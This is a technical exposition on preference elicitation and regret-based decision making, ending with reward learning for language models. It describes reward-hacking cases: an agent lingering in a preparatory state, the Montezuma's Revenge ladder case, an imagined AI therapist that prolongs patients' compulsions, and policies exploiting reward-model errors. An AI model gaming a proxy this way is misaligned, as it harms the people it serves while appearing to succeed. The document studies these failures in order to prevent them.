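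Adam and Destercke's alternative attaches a degree of confidence to each answer. A utility function that contradicts an answer given with confidence 0.7 keeps a "possibility" of 0.3 instead of being ruled out. If no utility function has a possibility of 1 after several answers, either the person made a mistake or the model is wrong. They tested this on 200 simulated users who answered at random 30 percent of the time. The average true regret at the end was 0.105 with ordinary minimax regret and 0.044 with the new method, which stopped when it found a contradiction, sometimes as early as the third question. The new method could also detect that a weighted sum was the wrong model for users who cared mostly about an option's worst feature, though detection took longer when users' preferences were closer to a weighted sum. This check would also miss cases where the model leaves out the user's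 true utility function but the user's answers never produce a contradiction.

The obvious precaution is to include more possibilities, but this affects the two criteria differently. Suppose the assistant adds the owner with the running program, who loses 40 if the assistant moves or deletes the folder. The max regrets become 40 for deleting, 40 for moving and 9 for clearing the cache, so an assistant using minimax regret now clears the cache, however rare such programs are. An assistant with a prior can give the new case a probability of 0.001, which lowers the expected utility of moving by only about 0.04 and leaves most decisions unchanged. It can therefore consider many more unlikely possibilities without becoming overcautious, but it has to get their small probabilities roughly right when the losses are large.

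## Answers that are noisy, undecided or misread

One wrong answer can remove a person's true utility function from the feasible utility set. People misclick and misremember, and sometimes they have no answer. A system can also draw the wrong conclusion from a sincere answer.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the disk-space assistant starts with *p* at 0.1 and the owner answers correctly nine times in ten. In 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of all cases, the owner needs the files and says so. In another 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent, the owner does not need them but says "I need them" by mistake. That answer is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, so it raises *p* only to 0.5.

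| Owner's answer | Probability of this answer | New *p* | Choice by expected utility | Choice if the assistant trusts the answer completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I need them" | 0.18 | 0.5 | Move to slow storage | Only clear a cache |
| "I don't need them" | 0.82 | 0.012 | Delete | Delete |

An assistant that fully trusts the answer deletes every utility function that contradicts it. After the answer "I need them", only one column of the original table remains. Clearing the cache then has a calculated max regret of zero, but its true regret is 9 if the answer was a mistake.

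Errors in the answers also make the question less valuable. Without asking, the best action is to delete the files, with an expected utility of 7. A perfect answer would raise this to 9, so its expected value of information (EVOI) is 2. With the error rate above, a Bayesian assistant reaches 8.35, so the EVOI falls to 1.35. An assistant that trusts every answer reaches only 7.99, losing about a quarter of that value.

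After "I need them", the Bayesian assistant asks again, because a second answer with the same error rate would be worth 1.05, more than the 0.5 penalty for asking. The other assistant has already reached zero regret, so it stops. But a second answer helps only if the errors in the two answers are independent. An owner who has confused this folder with another one will probably make the same mistake twice, and the Bayesian assistant will then put *p* at 0.9 and leave the files alone.

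A Bayesian assistant has to assume an error rate, which may be wrong. A wrong rate does little harm in this example because moving the files is the best response to "I need them" for any accuracy between 60 and about 96 percent. At 60 percent or below, the question is worthless because neither answer would change the decision to delete.

### Leaving room for errors

Regret-based systems usually treat each answer as a hard constraint. In *RIGA*, a minimax regret of zero counts as proof that the recommended option is the person's favorite. This inference is valid in its simulations, where answers contain no errors, but not when answers may be wrong.

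A simple repair, used by an earlier algorithm that *RIGA* reviews, NEMO-II, is to wait for a contradiction and then drop the oldest comparisons until the rest are consistent. If the disk owner says "I need them" and later "I don't", a system with this rule deletes the files, although there is no evidence that the later answer is right. A Bayesian assistant would give the two answers equal weight and return to its original *p*. Many mistakes also never produce a contradiction. As noted earlier, a system that always compares its recommendation with the worst rival can't encounter one.

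Other repairs allow for errors from the start. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) considers a cap on the total size of the errors and a cap on the number of wrong answers. With the first, choosing $x_l$ over $y_l$ in question $l$ no longer has to mean that $x_l$ has the higher utility. The system requires only that

$$u(x_l)\ \ge\ u(y_l)-\gamma_l\ \text{ for every answer } l,\qquad \sum_l\gamma_l\le\Gamma$$

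Here $\gamma_l\ge 0$ is the error in answer $l$, and $\Gamma$ is the maximum total error allowed. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* also allows for inconsistent answers. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a test of that method, with a similar cap on total error, on people recruited online.

Suppose the disk owner's weight on space, $w$, is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the owner prefers compressing the files to moving them. If the system treats this answer as a hard constraint, $w$ can be at most about 0.73, and the max regret of compressing falls to zero. If the system instead allows for an error of up to $\Gamma=0.1$, $w$ can be as high as 0.82, and the max regret of compressing is 0.1. This weaker guarantee still assumes that the owner's error is no larger than $\Gamma$. If $w$ is really 0.9, the owner's error was 0.19, and compressing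 the files also loses 0.19.

The assistant can instead assume a cap on the number of wrong answers. With a cap of one, a single "I need them" rules out nothing, so the assistant still moves the files, with a max regret of 3. It takes two such answers to rule out an owner with no use for the files. If errors are independent and each answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance of more than one mistake is 1 percent for two answers but 26 percent for ten. The worst-case guarantee therefore holds only with some probability, which falls as the conversation gets longer unless the cap rises too.

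Soft constraints keep every utility function but give less weight to the ones an answer contradicts. In Adam and Destercke's version, which uses possibility theory, an "I need them" given with confidence 0.9 leaves the contradicted utility function with a possibility of 0.1. One way to calculate regret is then to weight the max regret over both columns by 0.1 and the max regret over the column that fits the answer by 0.9, and add the two. Clearing the cache scores 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, and moving the files scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. The assistant clears the cache, but its score of 0.9 is no longer a limit on the loss, which is still 9 if the answer was wrong.

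Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work and suggested two approaches, approximate indifference constraints and a sensitivity analysis based on regret. A simple sensitivity check is to recalculate the regret as if one answer had been wrong. In the disk example, this raises the max regret of clearing the cache from 0 to 9, so the answer is worth confirming before acting on it.

### When a person can't decide

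Most of the methods so far force the person to choose. Regan and Boutilier mention in a footnote that a system could also accept "I'm not sure" by assuming the true value is within a small distance of the one in the question. In an earlier example, moving the files was worth between 50 and 90, and the assistant asked whether it was worth at least 70. A "yes" or a "no" leaves an interval 20 wide. If the assumed distance is 5, "I'm not sure" leaves an interval 10 wide, from 65 to 75, so it is more informative than either.

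This reading assumes that an undecided person finds the options about equally good. The person may instead have strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model someone with several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family. Each priority has a utility function and a weight. For a given question, let $s^+$ be the total weighted evidence for the first option and $s^-$ the total for the second. The person is

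- indifferent if $s^++s^-<\tau_r$, because nothing important is at stake
- conflicted if there is enough at stake but $|s^+-s^-|<\tau_\kappa(s^++s^-)$, because the two sides are too close
- otherwise able to decide.

Suppose both thresholds, $\tau_r$ and $\tau_\kappa$, are 0.25. Someone with evidence of 0.5 against 0.4 is conflicted, and someone with 0.1 against 0 is indifferent. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same answers from both people. Under the threshold model, a small fixed tolerance is also risky for a conflicted person. With $\tau_\kappa$ at 0.4 and total evidence of 0.9, that person's two sides could differ by as much as 0.36.

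There is some evidence that people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of 20 interviews in which people chose who should receive a kidney. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or describing the choice as difficult, and eight did so in at least two of their three choices.

To test how forced answers affect a learner, Flanigan and Si simulated a rule that picks one of five candidates, each with five features scored from 0 to 1. The simulated person gave each feature a weight, and the learner estimated these weights from pairwise comparisons of candidates. The learner chose its questions by information gain and assumed that answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated person followed that model when able to decide, but settled undecided cases in some other way. The experiment covered 40 random sets of weights,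 with both thresholds set to 0.25.

The results include a worst-case regret, which differs from max regret because it is a maximum over all possible groups of candidates rather than over utility functions. The researchers know the true weights, so they can search for the group in which the learned rule makes its most damaging choice. They divide the loss from that choice by the largest possible gap between the best and worst candidates in any group.

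| How the person settles undecided cases | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average regret is also measured relative to the gap between the best and worst candidates. The learned rules were therefore nearly optimal in typical cases but could be seriously wrong in unusual ones. More answers would not remove the bias toward similar candidates, because the learning algorithm treats that bias as a real preference.

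A second experiment let the person report indecision. The table shows the results with both thresholds set to 0.4. The weight error is the sum of the absolute errors in the individual weights, which can be at most 2.

| What the learner uses | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, including "undecided" | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced answers that follow Bradley-Terry exactly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
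| Only the decided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

With undecided answers included, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which real people might be willing to answer. An undecided answer can confine the weights to a narrow band, whereas a decided one shows only which side has more evidence. The results were almost the same whether or not the person distinguished conflict from indifference, and whether or not the learner knew the thresholds in advance. Forcing the person to choose worked better only when they were undecided about nearly everything.

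The simulation's assumptions favor this approach. Its simulated people always report indecision when indifferent, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might also say "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing. Even so, discarding undecided answers looks like a poor policy, since the questions people can't settle are not a random sample.

### Priorities that no single comparison reveals

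If the disk owner has two copies of a folder and wants to keep exactly one, the answer to "May I delete this copy?" depends on what the assistant does with the other. Flanigan and Si call a priority inseparable, as fairness often is, if the choice it favors in one case depends on what the rule does in others.

In their example, a rule assigns two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to either of two people. An egalitarian wants each person to get one, so the first good should go to whoever doesn't get the second. Because the second good could go to either person, the egalitarian reasons for giving the first to one or the other are equal and opposite, and the egalitarian priority cancels out of every comparison. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of single comparisons can then determine its weight.

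Now suppose this person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favoring Ann, a relative, a weight of 0.1. Only the preference for Ann shows up in the answers. A standard learner fits those answers perfectly and gives both goods to Ann, for a utility of 0.1. Splitting the goods would have given 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Less evenly balanced priorities do affect people's answers, but the learner misreads them. Under mild assumptions about how they weigh the other cases, someone who wants Ann to receive 55 percent of the goods and Ben 45 percent will lean slightly toward Ann in each comparison, so the learner again concludes that Ann should get everything. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weights. They haven't tested this, and turning a sentence about fairness into a utility function could introduce new errors.

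### Mistaking a means for an end

Even a firm and accurate answer can mislead a system that has the wrong model of how people answer. In a standard gamble, for example, an owner who is indifferent between 50 GB for certain and a 70 percent chance of 100 GB seems to give 50 GB a utility of 0.7. But if the owner treats a 70 percent chance as though it were 55 percent, the utility is 0.55. To avoid this error, *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) extends the polyhedral method to learn how a person distorts probabilities as well as how they value outcomes.

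For systems that act repeatedly, a more serious mistake is confusing immediate reward with long-term value, which Regan and Boutilier pointed out in 2009. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even slight confusion between the two can produce the worst possible policy.

Their example has three states, here called waiting, preparation and the goal. In each state the system can choose "move" or "stay".

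1. From waiting, "move" reaches preparation with a small probability ε at each step. Waiting has a reward of 0.
2. From preparation, "move" leads to the goal, and "stay" remains in preparation. Each step there has a reward of −1.
3. The goal has a large reward, *M*, and the system then returns to waiting.

If ε = 0.01 and *M* = 103, a system that always moves spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one preparing and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 103 = 102 over those 102 steps, an average of 1 per step, which is the best possible.

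The value of a state is the extra reward a system can expect from starting there, compared with this long-run average. If the value of waiting is set to 0, the value of the goal is 103 − 1 = 102. The value of preparation is −1 − 1 + 102 = 100, since the system receives −1, gives up the average reward of 1 for that step, and then reaches the goal. Preparation is almost as valuable as the goal, even though its immediate reward is negative.

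Marklund and colleagues define a confused proxy reward as a mixture, $(1-\beta)$ times the reward plus $\beta$ times the value, up to a change of scale. With β = 0.05, the numbers are:

| State | True reward | Long-term value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 100 | 4.05 |
| Goal | 103 | 102 | 102.95 |

The proxy reward is still much higher for the goal than for preparation. But a system that always moves now averages (4.05 + 102.95) / 102, or about 1.05 per step, while one that stays in preparation earns 4.05 per step. The system therefore prepares forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy. With these numbers, a β just over 0.02 is enough to cause this.

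The general theorem covers any fixed amount of confusion, however small. If β is at least β<sub>*</sub>, the best policy for the proxy reward is the worst for the true one whenever ε is below β<sub>*</sub>/3 and *M* is above 9/β<sub>*</sub>². The failure depends on two features of the example: the system can rarely revisit the rewarding state, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only as a means.

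Standard reward learning can produce this confusion by itself. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same state, one ending in $s$ and the other in $s'$. If they consider where each step leads, their choices depend on $V(s)-V(s')$, where $V$ is the value. A learner that assumes they judge only immediate reward fits the same choices with $\hat r(s)-\hat r(s')$. With enough comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward $\hat r$ equals $V$ plus a constant, so the learner has completely confused value with reward. If people compare longer sequences, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

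Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 case in which an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps encouraging patients with obsessive compulsive disorder to resist their compulsions for a minute, because it gets no more reward once they are cured. They acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and that the theorem covers only their small example.

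Designers can reward progress more safely with a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues cite. The method adds rewards without changing which policies are best. It rewards changes in a state's score instead of the score itself, so the system earns reward for reaching a preparatory state but none for staying there.

Allowing for the possibility of this confusion may not be enough. Suppose a system considers two possibilities: the proxy reward in the table is correct, or it contains 5 percent value. Always moving loses 3.0 per step if the proxy is correct, and staying in preparation loses 2 if it is confused. Without randomizing, minimax regret therefore still selects staying, as does expected utility unless the probability of confusion is above 60 percent. The system needs to ask about the policies themselves, for example whether the person would rather have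 it prepare forever or reach the goal about once every hundred steps. Regan and Boutilier note that comparing policies directly separates value from reward, but that people find it demanding.

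## Preferences that must hold when the options change

A decision with a max regret of zero is the best of those available, but it may not remain the best when new options appear. Suppose again that the disk owner's weight on space lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so that compressing the files is the best of the three options and the assistant stops asking questions. Later, a new storage plan frees all 100 GB and returns a file within six hours, a wait with a utility of 0.5 on the retrieval scale. The plan's overall utility is 0.12 higher than that of compressing if the weight is 0.7, and 0.12 lower if the weight is 0.3. The max regret of compressing has risen from 0 to 0.12, although the owner's preferences have not changed.

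Adding an option can only raise a decision's max regret, and removing a rival can only lower it. If the recommended option disappears, the old bound no longer helps the assistant choose. For example, without compression, the assistant must either leave the files or move them, and either choice could lose 0.4.

Questions chosen to reduce regret make such surprises more likely, because they skip the numbers that don't affect the current decision. Regan and Boutilier's questions, for example, left about two thirds of the uncertainty about rewards unresolved. The reward for a state that no good policy visits can harmlessly stay unknown until a new action makes that state easy to reach.

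A model that predicts all of a person's choices correctly may also be unsafe to reuse when the options change. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives an extreme example in which one option in every pair is better on every attribute. Any positive weights on the attributes then predict every answer, so we can't learn from the answers how the person would trade one attribute for another.

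When the options keep changing, a designer may therefore want to learn the whole utility function. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for allocating donor hearts in the United States.

### Comparing results instead of patients

US policy for adult heart transplants sorts patients into 68 priority tiers by medical urgency, blood match and distance from the donor, then ranks patients within each tier by waiting time. The system is under review, and one possible replacement is a weighted score like the one already used for lungs. To set such weights, officials have asked people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count for more. In studies of kidney allocation, participants often choose which of two patients should come first.

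Zilberstein and colleagues argue that both kinds of question confuse means with ends. Someone might favor patients with blood type O because they are harder to match, but few people could work out in their heads how that priority would affect waiting times and deaths. The effect depends on everyone else on the list and on which hearts arrive later. The answers also don't give a computer an overall objective to optimize.

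Participants in this study instead compared the results of whole allocation systems. In one question, option B gained 10.4 years of life per donor heart, compared with 9.7 for option A, and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it had 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

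Each set of results is a profile of six objectives, scaled so that higher is better. The profiles are hypothetical and don't have to be achievable under any current policy, so the answers don't depend on this year's supply of hearts or on the policies under discussion.

### A regret bound for every menu

Zilberstein and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six objectives. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so the weight vector $u$ can have length 1, meaning that its squares sum to 1. The profiles in the questions also have length 1. Among all such profiles, the one a person likes best is the profile equal to $u$ itself, which has a utility of 1. If the system picks a different profile $\hat u$, the person's regret is

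$$1-\hat u\cdot u=\tfrac12\,\lVert \hat u-u\rVert^2$$

For example, suppose there are two objectives, the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), and the system picks (0.8, 0.6). The utility is 0.96 and the regret is 0.04. The distance between the two vectors is about 0.28, and half its square is 0.04, the same as the regret.

Therefore, if the max regret over all unit-length profiles is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, every weight vector still in the feasible set is within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate. This is a demanding standard. Keeping the weight error to at most 0.05 requires a max regret of 0.00125, and a max regret of 0.01 still allows an error of 0.14.

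In return, the guarantee extends to other menus. Let $\hat x$ be the option that looks best under the estimated weights and $x^*$ the option that is really best. Since $\hat x$ scores at least as high as $x^*$ under $\hat u$, the loss from choosing it is

$$(x^*-\hat x)\cdot u\ \le\ (x^*-\hat x)\cdot(u-\hat u)\ \le\ \lVert x^*-\hat x\rVert\,\varepsilon$$

With six objectives that each run from 0 to 1, the distance between two options is at most $\sqrt6$, so the loss is at most about 0.12 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. A regret calculation for one particular menu can often give a tighter bound, but this one covers options nobody has thought of yet, provided the same six objectives describe them. If a new device kept hearts usable for longer at a high price, the six weights would not reflect how much people cared about the price.

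### How many questions are unavoidable

The weighted sum keeps the number of questions manageable. Without it, we might assume only that more of each objective is never worse. Among profiles with the same positive score on exactly half the objectives and zero on the rest, none is at least as good as another on every objective, so a person could approve of any selection of them and reject the others. There are 20 such profiles with six objectives and 184,756 with twenty. Zilberstein and colleagues use these profiles to prove that finding the best outcome for just two such people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

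For weighted sums, they prove a much lower minimum number of questions by counting. With $d$ objectives, the number of weight vectors too far apart to share one estimate grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$, and each needs its own set of answers. Each question has three possible answers, so $Q$ questions can produce at most $3^Q$ sets. The minimum is therefore proportional to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With six objectives and an error of 0.05, this gives about 14 questions, ignoring a constant.

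Ge and colleagues come close to this minimum with a binary search on one weight at a time. Their method needs a number of questions proportional to $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ when every answer is correct.

### Cutting planes, then sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm has two phases. The first narrows the set of possible weights much as the polyhedral methods of conjoint analysis do, with two profiles in each question. The number of questions this phase needs to reach the target is unpredictable, and it can stall when the target is precise. If it hasn't reached the target after 30 questions, the algorithm moves to the second phase.

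The second phase adapts a method from Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*. The computer lays out millions of candidate profiles, spaced so that at least one is close to any possible weight vector. Since a person's favorite profile equals their weight vector, finding the favorite also finds the weights:

1. Take the candidate that looks best after the first phase, and discard every profile that could not beat it under any remaining weights.
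2. Draw a small random sample of the other candidates, and ask the person enough comparisons to sort it from best to worst.
3. Discard every candidate that, given this order, cannot beat the top of the sample.
4. Repeat until only a few candidates remain, then ask the person to compare those.

The third step can remove many profiles that the person has never seen, because the utility is a weighted sum. Someone who would give up five percentage points of the transplant rate for one more year of life per heart would also give up ten points for two more years. On average, a round of sieving removes at least half of the candidates, which limits the expected number of questions to an amount proportional to $d^2\log^2(1/\varepsilon)\log(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$, plus the 30 from the first phase. This limit is well above the theoretical minimum, but it is known before the questions begin.

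The researchers compared the algorithms on 20 random weight vectors with six objectives and at most 250 questions. Random questions never reached the target accuracy. For precise targets, sieving alone took more than 100 questions, and cutting planes alone took up to about 50. The combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either of these or a minimax regret method that used the conversion above, and almost the same number as Ge and colleagues' binary search.

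The binary search did much worse when answers contained errors. The combined algorithm had 30 percent less error, although with the most noise its error still reached about 0.35, seven times the target. Ge and colleagues also describe a version that repeats each question and uses the majority answer. The number of repetitions grows with $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer to the closest questions that matter. A person who is right 60 percent of the time would need 16 times as many repetitions as one who is right 90 percent of the time, which few people would tolerate.

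### The study with real participants

Twenty-six people completed the heart transplant survey, which the researchers had shared with academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. The results therefore come from people willing to finish a long survey and may not represent patients, donors' families or the public.

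Each participant then answered ten random questions that the algorithm had not used. The learned utilities predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80.0 percent excluding the "too close to call" responses. Counting predictions that missed by no more than 0.1 in utility as correct raised the second figure to 93.6 percent. Someone with a linear utility who made no mistakes would score 100 percent on this easier measure, because weights within 0.05 of the truth can misjudge a pair of these profiles by only about 0.07. The proven accuracy of 0.05 didn't fully hold for these participants, whether because they made mistakes or because a weighted sum doesn't quite describe what they want.

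Language models predicted participants' choices no better than the linear utilities did. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three models. The linear utilities predicted 82.3 percent of this group's test answers, while the models predicted between 64.6 and 73.1 percent. GPT-6 Luna reached 79.2 percent when the prompt also included the person's linear utility, the best result for any method with a language model. That is only about four answers out of 130 fewer than the linear utilities predicted, and none of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026. The comparison gives no reason to replace the linear utility, but it is too small to show that people's explanations contain nothing useful.

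The researchers combined the participants' preferences by averaging their weights. Maximizing the resulting utility also maximizes the average of the individual utilities, and if every individual estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, so is the average. But the average depends on how the analyst scales each person's weights. For example, one person might care only about years of life, while another cares equally about years of life and survival on the waiting list. If each person's weights sum to 1, the average weight on years of life is 0.75. If each person's weight vector has length 1 instead, years of life gets 0.71 of the total weight.

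Averaged across participants, years of life gained had a weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list had a weight of 0.28. Participants disagreed a good deal. The weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a different group of 26 people could have produced noticeably different priorities.

### What the ratio of 0.95 measures

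The researchers then looked for an allocation policy that maximizes this average utility. Their simulator uses historical records of patients and donors. A program computed the best allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of which patients and hearts would arrive. A neural network then learned to imitate those choices without knowing future arrivals, a method the team had introduced in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026). They tested the policy on April to December 2019.

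| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Most years of life | Optimized policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
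| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles each heart travels | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's utility divided by the utility of the allocation made with perfect foresight. In the theory of online algorithms, the term usually refers to a worst-case guarantee, but here it is an average over nine simulated months. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave all preferences unchanged but change the ratios of the current and optimized policies to 0.84 and 0.97.

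Differences in utility avoid this problem. The optimized policy closes 84 percent of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight. A policy that gives the heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life closes 77 percent, without using anyone's elicited preferences. Most of the improvement therefore comes from predicting survival, and the other five weights contribute much less. The clearest benefit of the full set of weights is fairness, since the optimized policy has higher transplant rates for both disadvantaged groups. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) had already reported that a policy based only on the present match did considerably better than the current rules because it accounted for predicted deaths.

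All these figures also depend on how accurate the survival predictions are and how hospitals behave. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), by the same five researchers, warns that hospitals and organ procurement organizations respond strategically when the rules change. A simulation based on behavior under the old rules could therefore overstate the gain from new ones.

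### The price of a reusable utility function

About 40 questions would be a lot for a single choice. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) saves effort by looking only for one lottery over outcomes that everyone accepts, without recovering anyone's full utility function. The sieving method can also run on a finite list of real options instead of the grid of hypothetical profiles, but it then guarantees only a nearly best choice from that list, not accurate weights.

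A regret-based system doesn't have to start again when the options change. It can keep the feasible utility set, recompute the max regret and resume asking questions. When the six-hour storage plan appears, the assistant can ask the disk owner to choose between that plan and compression. The old bound becomes dangerous only if the system keeps relying on it. This approach works well when the person is still available and there is time to ask. It works less well for heart allocation, where officials would have to bring the participants back whenever donor supply or medical practice changed. However, Zilberstein and colleagues tested their weights in only one historical period, so the advantage of reusing them has been argued but not shown experimentally.

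A designer who knows roughly where the system will be used can ask fewer questions by learning only the preferences that matter there. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) describes a method that picks the question expected to make the remaining plausible reward functions agree most about behavior in the new setting. In one simulation, the system asked about a feeding robot with one type of arm, then used the learned reward on a robot with another type. In a second, it learned what makes good writing from a Reddit forum on pet health and applied it to a philosophy forum. In both cases, the method learned a better reward for the new setting than choosing questions by information gain did. All the users were simulated, and the designer had to describe the new setting in advance.

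A system can also learn from corrections as new situations arise. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a system that acts for one person in a series of tasks. Whenever it does worse than the person would have by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person shows it the right behavior. If the system can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because each one gives a yes-or-no answer about every state at once. If it has to take the tasks as they come, the number of mistakes is still limited, even over an endless series, but the limit is high. With six features and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is 443 mistakes. They also prove that some mistakes are unavoidable in the worst case. So many mistakes may be acceptable for an assistant whose errors are easy to undo, but not for one that deletes files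 or allocates donor hearts.

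## Training language models on an uncertain reward

As training continues, a language model finds responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The reward model's score, or proxy reward, then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called reward over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023 by training on one reward model and using a stronger one to stand in for true quality. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept climbing, but the stronger model's scores peaked and then fell, as recounted in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026).

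### Why an accurate reward model is not enough

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the ordinary responses to a prompt are all worth 2, and the reward model scores them correctly. One odd response is worth −5, but the reward model scores it 5. If that response makes up one in a thousand of the examples used to test the reward model, the average error is only 0.01. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score gives the odd response every time, so its regret is 7.

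Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low enough average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which the trained policy can still have high regret. In the example, an average error below 0.007 would rule out the failure, because the reward model could not overrate the odd response by the necessary 7 points. If the response appeared only once in a million examples, the error would have to be below 0.000007.

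The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy helps if it is strong enough. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. If the reference policy gives the odd response one time in a thousand, the trained policy gives it 2 percent of the time when τ is 1 and 96 percent of the time when τ is 0.3. But a rare response that really is worth 5 would also stay at 2 percent under the stronger penalty. Wang and colleagues similarly object that the penalty limits the damage a faulty proxy can do without correcting the proxy.

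### Reward ensembles

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. The scores should be similar for responses like those in the training data and differ more for unusual ones, so a large difference can serve as a warning. The combined score may be the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for differences among the scores.

Taking the lowest score for each response separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 3 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 3. The lowest score for each response is 0, but a policy that gives each one half the time earns 1.5 on average whichever model is right. Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share, which is likely when they learn from the same data. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward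 errors but do not eliminate it.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

An ensemble considers a handful of reward functions. Wang and colleagues consider every reward function close to the learned one. They start from the fact that different users would give the same response different rewards, so the truth is a distribution over reward functions. Their ambiguity set contains all distributions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward. This distance measures how much the rewards must change, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Since a policy's expected reward depends only on each response's average reward, the set reduces to something much simpler. If $\hat r_i$ is the proxy reward of response $i$ and $s_i$ is its true average reward, then for each prompt

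$$\sum_i |s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta$$

This is a feasible utility set centered on the proxy, and δ is a budget for the total error. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the policy gives response $i$. A developer could then choose among three objectives:

- Expected proxy reward: maximize $\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$, as though the proxy were correct.
- Worst-case value: maximize the lowest expected reward over the set, which is maximin.
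- Worst-case regret: minimize the largest gap between the best response and the policy's expected reward, which is minimax regret with randomization allowed.

An adversary lowers the policy's value the most by using the whole budget to reduce the reward of the policy's most likely response, so the worst-case value is $\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$.

An adversary who wants to increase regret does better by raising the reward of a rival response $j$. Each point added to the rival raises the regret by $1-\pi_j$, because the policy already gives that response with probability $\pi_j$. Taking a point away from another response $i$ raises the regret by only $\pi_i$, which can't be larger. The max regret is therefore

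$$\max_j\,[\,\hat r_j+\delta(1-\pi_j)\,]-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the budget is 2.

| Objective | Probabilities of the three responses | Expected proxy reward | Worst-case value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected proxy reward | 100%, 0%, 0% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
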